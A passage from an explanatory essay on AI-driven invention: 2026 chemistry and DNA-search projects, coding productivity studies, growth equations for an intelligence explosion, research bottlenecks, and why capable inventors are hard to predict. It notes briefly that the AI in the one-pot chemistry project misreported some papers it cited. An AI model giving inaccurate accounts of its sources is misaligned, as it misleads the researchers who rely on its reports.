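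The chemists tested the products themselves and found the cause. Almost all of the 384 experiments contained two ingredients that were incompatible, and neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. One experiment without the troublesome ingredient had worked.

The chemists did a few experiments by hand, then told Gemini and Maria to replace that ingredient and vary the other conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last rounds, the robots ran seven one-pot reactions, and six gave the intended product. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds.

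These figures do not measure the AI's skill at chemistry, because a round of 96 experiments deliberately varies the conditions and many of them should fail. The recovery after the first round is more informative. The AI's plan was varied enough that one experiment avoided a mistake that affected nearly all the others, but chemists had to work out what the mistake was. As with TEMPO, testing many things at once made up for gaps in chemical judgement.

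The companies describe the process as "near-autonomous". They also report that most of the molecules the reaction produces are absent from two large commercial catalogues (*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*). This suggests that the reaction gives chemists access to unfamiliar molecules, although some may be missing from the catalogues because nobody wants them. The researchers also found that the AI had misreported some of the papers it cited. They think more computing power would fix some of the system's weaknesses, while others need better methods. So far the evidence comes from the two companies' own preprint, and other laboratories can now try to reproduce the results.

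Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says the project took 31 days. The TEMPO project took three months with an older model, but the difference is weak evidence that better models invent faster. The two projects had different goals, the later one used only about 500 robotic experiments, and Molecule.one's staff had more practice by then. Neither figure includes the years spent developing the laboratory. The founders began working together in 2018, and Byrski says that designing a laboratory for AI models to use still sounded strange four years ago.

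### A pattern in DNA and an argument about credit

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier that year. Agents running on its Claude models read the literature on hard biological problems and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test in experiments. The laboratory's first result came from 950 agents that searched for 21 hours among the millions of DNA sequences biologists have collected. The agents found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme, and Anthropic says nobody had described this pattern before. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* points out that the agents did not find a new enzyme gene.

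The company compared the pattern to the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Japanese researchers noticed those repeats in 1987. Biologists took some twenty years to show that they are part of a defence against viruses, and the editing tool followed only in 2012. Anthropic's agents have done something like noticing the repeats, and nobody knows whether their pattern will lead to a similar discovery or invention.

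Some biologists objected to the comparison. One argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly publicly agreed. This objection is about how important the result is, so it would apply even if the agents had found everything by themselves.

A research group in Copenhagen raised a different objection, about credit. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports the group's claim that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because a laboratory can study something for years before it publishes a description. But the dispute affects how to interpret the 21 hours. If the agents had no access to the group's work, they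 quickly found something that specialists had considered worth years of study, which would be impressive even if they were not first. If the group's findings helped them, the 21 hours are very weak evidence of how fast AI can make discoveries.

Disputes of this kind may become common. Scientists increasingly discuss unpublished work with the same AI systems that companies use for research, and an outsider has no simple way to trace where an agent's idea came from. In the TEMPO project, chemists could search a database of published reactions to judge whether the idea was new, but no such database covers what people have told a chatbot.

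The search may still be valuable. Biologists have far more sequences than they can examine, and agents that pick out a few worth a closer look would save them a lot of work. But this case is weaker evidence for the claim about invention than the other three, because the search has not yet produced anything that does a job.

### Does faster coding produce new products?

If laboratory work holds invention back, the effect of AI should show up first in software, which needs no chemicals or robots. AI agents have made programming faster, but it is less clear that they have produced many new things that people want.

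One of the most ambitious coding projects of 2026 was the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, with the help of AI agents. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported on the port in July 2026. Rust's main attraction is that its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many memory-handling mistakes that Zig leaves the programmer to catch.

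Porting a program is close to an ideal task for AI. The old program defines what the new one should do, so any difference in behaviour counts as an error, and the old program's tests can catch many of these errors. AlphaEvolve similarly depends on a reliable score. A new product has no old version to compare it with, so someone has to decide what it should do.

After a successful port, the program does the same things as before, perhaps with fewer crashes. The port is still useful evidence about speed, because rewriting a large program can occupy a team for months or years, and companies tend to put it off because it gives customers nothing new. If agents can do such work quickly, programmers will be able to attempt projects they would once have rejected. The port itself is better described as good engineering than as an invention, though some of those projects may be inventions.

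Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at software more broadly and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while the number of releases rose by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The gap has several possible explanations. Writing code is only part of making software, and people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and fix what breaks. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more work waiting for them. Programmers may also put more into each release, a real improvement that the number of releases doesn't measure. Or they may be writing more code than they need, since an extra thousand lines now take little effort.

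The missing downloads are harder to explain away, although downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A program for a few hundred specialists may be very valuable but have few downloads. Downloads also depend on how much time people have to try new software, and that time doesn't increase just because there is more software. On the other hand, a release is often just a new version of an old program, so even the 30% probably overstates the increase in new products. The study does not support the idea that doubling the amount of coding doubles the number of useful inventions.

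Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the parts of research that come before and after the coding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results as research. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

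Two papers are a small sample, and the judges were not neutral. Researchers who have spent months on a question have their own answer in mind and may be hard to please. But they also know the difficulties better than anyone, so a rejection by both papers' authors is hard to dismiss. Machine learning should suit agents particularly well because its experiments are programs, which the agents could write and run. However, they had no automatic score for whether an experiment was worth doing or whether its result meant anything.

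This may also explain why the chemistry projects look more successful. In those projects, chemists read the AI's best proposals and rejected most of them before a robot mixed any chemicals. An agent that works alone has to make those choices itself, and its bad choices end up in the final paper.

### How much did people contribute?

The table compares the four laboratory projects with the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

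| Project | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Protein mixture (GPT-5, Ginkgo) | Designed more than 36,000 mixtures and analysed the results | Chose the technique and test protein; ran the robots; worked around an impossible volume |
| TEMPO additive (GPT-5.4, Maria) | Chose the sulfonamides, proposed the additive, planned and analysed 10,080 reactions | Chose the reaction; steered the ideas; picked four proposals; ruled out a solvent; repeated 14 pairs by hand |
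| One-pot reaction (Gemini 4 Argon, Maria) | Chose the reaction, planned and analysed the robotic experiments | Set the one-pot rule; adjusted plans; found the incompatible ingredients; did some experiments by hand |
| DNA pattern (Claude) | Read papers, searched sequences and proposed the pattern | Set up the laboratory; tested the hypotheses |
| Machine-learning research (Claude Opus 4.8) | Did all the engineering | Supplied the questions; rejected both results |

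AI completed most of the tasks in every row. It is still some way from inventing unaided, because people did the tasks that could make a project fail if done badly. Choosing four proposals out of thousands may take an afternoon, but a bad choice wastes weeks of experiments. The one-pot reaction would probably have failed if chemists had not worked out what went wrong in the first round. People also supplied easily overlooked things, such as a laboratory that software can operate and a protein that glows.

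The inventions are modest. Each one improves or extends something specialists were already doing, and none is a new medicine or a new kind of machine. Byrski considers the TEMPO method ready for use in drug discovery, but OpenAI cautions that the project does not show that it will work under manufacturing conditions. Companies also choose which projects to announce, so the record shows what these systems can do when a project goes well but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

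AI could still speed up invention without inventing anything unaided. If a chemist who used to run one project can supervise ten, research gets faster even though every project still needs a chemist. The useful measure would be the hours of skilled human work per confirmed result, including hours spent on projects that failed. A 31-day project could take a few hours of a chemist's time or the whole month for a team of ten, and these would affect the pace of invention very differently.

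## How much faster could technology develop, and what would slow it?

The standard economic model of innovation implies that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade if AI systems could do all the thinking in research. But research also takes experiments, equipment and permission to proceed, and none of these becomes ten times faster just because the thinking does. The speed-up therefore depends on how far extra thinking can make up for these slower steps, which varies greatly between fields.

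### The research equation

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who later wrote about ideas as combinations. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in this form:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology. Economists infer it from how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and machinery.
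- Ȧ is the yearly increase in A, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of technology.
- S is research effort, which for most of history has meant the number of researchers.
- α (alpha) is a constant for how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress becomes when more people do research at the same time.
- β (beta) sets how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

The equation includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Economists call one of them "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. With the usual assumption of 0.75, progress would be only about 30 times as fast.

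The other kind is "fishing out", where people tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ideas take more work. With β at 2.4, each time A doubles, the same researchers can achieve only about a fifth of the previous growth rate.

The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The four economists found a similar pattern in farming and medicine. Across the economy, research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

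Fitting the equation to this record gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The value of 0.75 is partly a guess, because the record does not show clearly how much of the slowdown comes from duplicated work and how much from harder ideas.

Technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing, because new ideas get harder to find. In the equation, technology (A) then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort (S). Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by about 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. The world's population is growing by only about 1% a year, and that rate is falling, so in the long run people may need AI researchers just to maintain the present pace.

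### A century of progress in a decade

A hundred years of growth at 1.25% multiplies A by about 3.5. To fit this into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast, by about 12.5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the research effort needed in three steps:

1. To raise the growth rate tenfold at once, S has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. Ideas then get harder ten times as fast, so S has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that is a factor of about 29.
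3. Multiplying the two factors gives a rise of roughly 620-fold.

If research effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about once a year, or grow roughly 1,000-fold in a decade. Human researchers cannot supply this, since growth of 4% a year adds up to less than 50% over the same period.

The paper's conservative projection starts at parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. From then on, AI software becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power for running it doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. (A later passage gives ten billion-fold, which does not match the paper's table.) In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and research effort rises a hundred trillion-fold.

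Ten million is about 16,000 times 620, yet by the paper's calculation it would bring only about three centuries of progress instead of one, because fishing out uses up nearly all of the extra effort. The estimate already includes this effect at full strength, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find does not alone refute it.

### What the estimate assumes

Parity is the assumption that matters most, because if AI systems can do most of the thinking but not all of it, the remaining part could hold back everything else. The chemistry projects of 2026 still depended on people for important decisions, so AI had not yet reached parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come within a few years.

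The equation also treats research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same simplification can also make the estimate too low. If later AI systems are much better researchers than any person, counting them in human equivalents may miss most of what they add.

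The estimate is also weak because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Economists fitted the equation to a period in which research effort grew 20-fold over ninety years, but the projection applies it to a ten-million-fold rise over ten years. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic formula, in which each tenfold rise in researchers adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times more effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that once that effect is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

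The basic equation also leaves out equipment and physical work. An extended version includes them by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs, P, so that S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The exponent 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P does not grow, C has to rise nearly 10,000-fold to raise S 620-fold. The conservative projection is still about a thousand times higher than that.

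In this formula, however, enough thinking can make up for any lack of equipment. That may be roughly true for small changes, because a chemist who plans well needs fewer experiments. It is much less believable when the amount of thinking grows ten-million-fold while the number of laboratories stays the same.

### Have the trends of early 2025 continued?

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their projection on trends from early 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent estimates for several of those trends. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks another, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

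| Trend | Figure used in early 2025 | More recent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training a leading model | Grows 4.5 times a year | 4 to 5 times a year, with little data since 2024 |
| Efficiency of training methods | Grows 3 times a year | 1.5 to 10 times a year |
| Computing power for running models | Grows 2.5 times a year | Total AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3 to 7 months, depending on the period |

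None of these trends has clearly slowed, and the length of tasks has recently grown faster. The estimates for training methods vary so much partly because researchers count different things. The lowest covers only the first stage of training for small models, while the highest covers every stage. The early-2025 figure also leaves out improvements made after the main training, which MacAskill and Moorhouse informally estimate add another factor of three a year.

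Growth could still stall. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They add that AI companies could "run out of GDP", meaning the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever-larger investments.

The conservative projection could still hold if no new computers were built after parity. Efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year would alone multiply research effort by almost 10,000 in a decade. That is far more than 620, but only about as much as the version with fixed equipment requires. Efficiency might also improve more slowly without new computers, because past gains came while computing power was growing quickly.

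AI systems are becoming cheaper, more numerous and better at well-defined tasks, but these trends don't measure how much research the systems can do. Nobody has a good measure of AI research effort across science and engineering, and this weakens the argument more than uncertainty about any of the growth rates does.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

If AI sped up its own improvement, parity would come sooner, and research effort would then grow faster than in the conservative projection. Chan and colleagues study this possibility with the same kind of equation, where A now stands for the quality of AI software and S for the research done to improve it.

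Suppose AI does all of this research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. As the software improves, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

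The figures from Bloom and his co-authors give an r of about 0.3 for the economy as a whole. This helps explain why earlier technologies did not set off runaway progress, even though better tools have always helped people make better tools. AI software may be different. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and only one of the three has a 90% interval entirely above 1.

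Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times faster than it is now after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that each extra researcher makes the others more productive instead of getting in their way. One possible reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers and produced some of the progress attributed to them. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimate of r too high. Even if r is right, with a λ of 0.75 the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

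All of this describes what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. Their test multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research, which is similar to r. They set it at about 1.
- The effect of more efficient software on AI ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate this effect at 6.5.
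- The effect of AI ability on research effort, meaning how much more research gets done when the score rises by one point.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point has to add about 15% to research effort. To see how much a point adds now, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, less than the 15% needed. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

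It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but a different estimate of how fast AI software improves could reverse that conclusion. The return of 1 is based on AI software becoming three times as efficient each year. If the highest recent estimate, ten times a year, were correct and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The economists also expect the benefit per point to keep rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

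Tadepalli reaches a similar position by a different method. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It has to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. It also has to become more efficient, or a fixed stock of computers will be spread too thinly over the tasks it can do. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have to be above 1, but the uncertainty range for each extends well below 1. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains accounted for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined.

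His model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers use for experiments. This omission could be serious, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

AI researchers were already divided on whether AI could greatly speed up technological progress before these estimates were made. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them to suppose that machines could do every task as well as people. It then asked about the argument that a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, almost unchanged since 2016.

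Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up only part of technology. AI could become very good at improving software and solving mathematical problems, where it can check its own work, without becoming equally good at designing an engine or running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### When one step stays slow

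Suppose a 100-day research project spends 80 days on reading, thinking and coding and 20 on laboratory work. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days. The laboratory work still takes 20 days, so the project takes 20.8 days and is only 4.8 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in computers that split a task among many processors.

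Laboratory work now takes up 96% of the project's time. Making the thinking another ten times faster would save less than a day, while halving the laboratory work to ten days would make the whole project more than nine times faster than it was originally. So once AI has sped up the thinking, the best way to accelerate research is to speed up whatever is still slow.

Many experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. A plant breeder has to wait for a harvest. An engineer testing whether a battery lasts ten years can heat it or charge it faster, but this only partly imitates ageing. The delays are worst when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because the experiments can't be run at the same time.

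Clinical trials can keep the gain small. A medicine might take three years to design and test in the laboratory, then seven more for trials and review. If AI cut the first three years to eleven days, patients would get the medicine after about seven years instead of ten, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster.

Construction also causes delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that new power stations and high-tech factories typically take one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took only ten months. An inventor who needs a new kind of factory to test a process has to wait for it to be built. Regulators may also need time to examine a design, and they cannot examine ten times as many without more staff or better tools.

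Progress can still be fast when each invention faces a long wait. If companies tested ten times as many medicines side by side, ten times as many could reach patients each year once the first seven years had passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that fixed delays in general would postpone a technology explosion but not prevent it. But running ten times as many medical trials would require far more patients, doctors and money.

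### Weak links and slow adoption

Some economists think the slowest steps will limit the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Economists call such theories "weak link" models. Automating one more task helps, but the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the time and cost.

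In Tadepalli's model of AI research, how much AI can raise research output depends on σ (sigma), a measure of how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, and computing power is unlimited, research output can rise to at most (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could achieve alone.

With σ at 0, no task can make up for another, so if AI can do 80% of the tasks, the speedup is limited to five times, as in the 100-day project. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, the limit rises to about 62 times. With σ at 1, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume when they combine thinking with equipment, there is no limit. Much of the disagreement between them and the weak-link economists is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody has measured for most fields of technology.

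The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found much more growth in coding than in software releases, as one would expect if weak links matter. But the study covers tools that help programmers with part of their work, so it cannot show what would happen if AI could also design the product, test it and talk to customers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will need about as long to adapt to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think AI methods could improve quickly without daily life changing as fast.

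Their argument is stronger for products in wide use than for inventions, because a research team can build a working prototype without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Slow adoption still affects invention indirectly, since engineers learn a lot from how products fail in use, and sales pay for the next round of research. Adoption can also be fast when the user is a single company. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% between January 2025 and May 2026.

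### Can AI get round the bottlenecks?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even with slow experiments and scarce equipment, partly because AI could choose experiments much better than people do. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning each experiment and analysing the data. Scientists today rarely think for more than a few weeks about an experiment that takes a day.

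This is plausible up to a point. Many experiments fail for avoidable reasons, as with the two incompatible ingredients in the one-pot reaction. About nine in ten medicines that enter clinical trials never reach the market, so better choices at the start could save a lot of time. But planning cannot supply information that nobody has yet, such as the effect of TEMPO, so some experiments are still necessary.

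Simulation could replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what it did in one year. This success depended on training data from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and few fields have records as large and consistent. Drug designers also need to know more than a protein's shape.

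Robots could do more of the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person, but expect rapid improvement and falling prices. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production. If robots followed the same pattern, they would be 97.5% cheaper by the time factories made a billion a year. A billion a year is about ten times world car production, so building the factories would take years even with excellent designs. Laboratory robots could come much sooner, because a laboratory can be built around what a machine does well.

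The paper also argues that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. Rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology might be enough, even with no advances at all in medicine or particle physics. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the paper concedes in a footnote, averages are misleading when one part of the economy becomes very productive, since its prices often fall and its share of spending shrinks. A thousand years of progress in pure mathematics would not give people the medicines, houses and power stations that a century of ordinary progress would.

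The replies show that the slow steps can become faster, but not by how much. For research to become ten times faster overall, the steps that AI cannot speed up must take less than a tenth of the original total time. Software projects may already meet this condition, but drug development is far from meeting it unless regulators accept much shorter trials.

### An intermediate view

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between these two sides in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much more intelligence would help with a given task when other things are also scarce. He listed five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

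- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, and so do buildings.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Particle physicists, for example, need results from larger accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even for a very capable AI.
- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and their own unwillingness to change.
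- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI strongly at first and less over time. An AI system might design an experiment that can be run in a dish instead of a live animal, or find a way to collect the missing data. Human constraints may also loosen, though physical laws will not. He predicted that powerful enough AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

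This is about as fast as a century in a decade, but Amodei doesn't assume that thinking can replace everything else. He argues that a small number of breakthroughs, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that talented people could have made many of them years earlier. He also thinks trials take so long partly because most medicines have weak effects, which are hard to detect. A medicine that works very well needs a smaller and shorter trial. The Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year, are some evidence for his view, although governments treated them as urgent and paid for production in advance. Amodei's company sells AI to researchers, so he has a financial interest in optimistic forecasts.

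### Which fields would speed up most?

Acceleration is most plausible in software and mathematics, where checking an attempt is quick and a failed one does no harm. A tenfold speed-up in writing and improving programs would not be surprising, although people would still take time to decide what they want and to trust the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation.

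Research on AI itself is almost as well placed. Its experiments are programs, and the companies that do it have the money and motive to automate it. But it also depends on physical hardware, because training a leading model can take three months or more and occupies computers that somebody has to build and power.

The next group is fields in which a good simulation can do most of the testing, such as chip design, some materials science and the early search for drug molecules. AI could examine far more designs than people can, so the best candidates should improve quickly. The speed-up in finished inventions will be smaller, because someone has to make each candidate and check whether the simulation was right.

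Laboratory chemistry and biology could also speed up considerably where robots can run thousands of small experiments at once. The limit is the number and variety of experiments the equipment can handle. A company can raise this limit by building more laboratories, so extra money can speed up these fields more than it can medicine.

Progress is likely to be slower in aircraft, power stations and other large machines. Computers can improve the designs, but a full-size prototype takes years to build, and a serious failure can kill people. Medicine faces similar delays, but better candidate treatments could shorten some trials and make many others unnecessary.

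AI is least likely to speed up research where results take decades to appear. To learn whether a treatment slows human ageing, researchers have to follow people as they age, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Particle physics has a similar problem when only a larger accelerator can test a theory's predictions. AI may produce excellent theories and treatments in these fields within days, but people could still wait many years to find out which ones work.

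## Why is a more capable inventor harder to predict?

A more capable inventor is harder to predict because it finds good designs that other people would miss. But the better an inventor is at reaching its goals, the easier it is to predict that it will reach them. An engineer may be sure that an AI system will find a lighter bracket and still have no idea what the bracket will look like.

### Three sources of surprise

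An agent can surprise people by searching better than they do, by searching where they seldom look, or by using facts they don't know. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas, covers all three in its entry *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the options it might choose.

Chess is the classic example of better search. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same board, pieces and rules as its opponents. Its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, because anyone who could foresee them would have played as well as Deep Blue. A grandmaster could often work out afterwards why a move was strong, but people could not examine enough positions to find it first.

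An AI system can also surprise more capable people by searching among designs they neglect. Engineers tend to draw symmetrical parts, for example, because these are easier to calculate and make. A crude program that changes shapes at random produces lopsided parts just as readily, and these are occasionally better. Some such designs have surprised experts, and Arbital puts most anecdotes about surprising algorithms in this group. The TEMPO additive is a milder case, because GPT-5.4 proposed it despite an imperfect grasp of the chemistry.

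A more capable inventor may use facts that people don't know, in which case they would not recognise its solution as one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability and gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand, which cools it. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature would not see why this cools a house.

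But if somebody switched on an air conditioner, the 11th-century householder would feel the cold air at once. A test can show that an invention works even when nobody watching can explain it.

Human-level intelligence is enough to cause this kind of surprise. People in the 11th century were presumably about as intelligent as people today, but they didn't know the physics discovered since then. A large group of human-level AI researchers could create a similar gap in knowledge by learning things faster than people could keep up with. New facts often come from experiments, though, so slow laboratory work would slow the growth of this gap. An AI system that only searches better among known facts would not have to wait for new experiments.

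### Sure of the winner, unsure of the moves

When people face an agent more capable than themselves, they become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state after the novelist Vinge, who ran into the problem when writing fiction. He once submitted a story about a person with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

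Suppose an amateur watches a strong program play a game of 40 turns, and at each turn five moves look equally good. The amateur has a one-in-five chance of guessing each move, so if the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing the whole game is (1/5)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸. In a real game the chance would vary from turn to turn, because earlier moves give some clue to the player's plan. But even if those clues raised it to one in two at every turn, the chance of guessing the whole game would be only about one in a trillion.

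The amateur can still predict the winner with near certainty. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points. The gap between the best programs and a typical club player is more than 1,600 points.

A person can be sure how a game will end without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, explains this with a thought experiment. For each position, he estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a computer picks its moves at random according to those estimates. At every turn, Yudkowsky's forecast for the computer is exactly the same as his forecast for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely is probably a blunder when the computer makes it, but when Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen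 something that Yudkowsky missed.

A capable agent is therefore unpredictable in a different way from dice. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a modern chess program. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but nobody can work out all their consequences. A stronger player can work out more of them, so a surprising move from Stockfish is evidence of a consequence its opponent had not seen.

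A forecaster can also be honest about uncertainty without being useful. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, someone who knows nothing about chess can give each a probability of 1/37. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because events given a 1 in 37 chance happen 1 time in 37, but they don't help anyone prepare. A test of how well experts foresee AI inventions would have to reward them for narrowing down the options as well as for admitting what they don't know.

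In *Belief in Intelligence*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky gives the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. One reader of the post compared this with a thermostat, which will keep a room at about 20°C next week even though nobody can say exactly when it will switch the heating on. The comparison makes Vingean uncertainty easier to understand, because a thermostat also responds to circumstances in ways that keep the result the same while its actions vary.

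### From moves to inventions

People who know an inventor's goal can predict something about what a device will do, but little about how it will work. Suppose a company asks a very capable AI system for a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram. If people expect it to succeed, a car maker can start planning cars with a longer range, but a mining company still doesn't know which metal the battery will need.

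People can sometimes work out more about an invention than its purpose. Arbital gives the example of finding a well-designed alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. Metal pipes would suggest that something had to keep its shape, and superconducting cables that the machine moves electrical energy. The same reasoning can work before a machine exists. If a device will use a lot of power in a small space, it will need some way to get rid of heat, however clever its designer is. But there are many ways to remove heat, and knowing that a device needs one isn't enough to predict which one the designer will choose.

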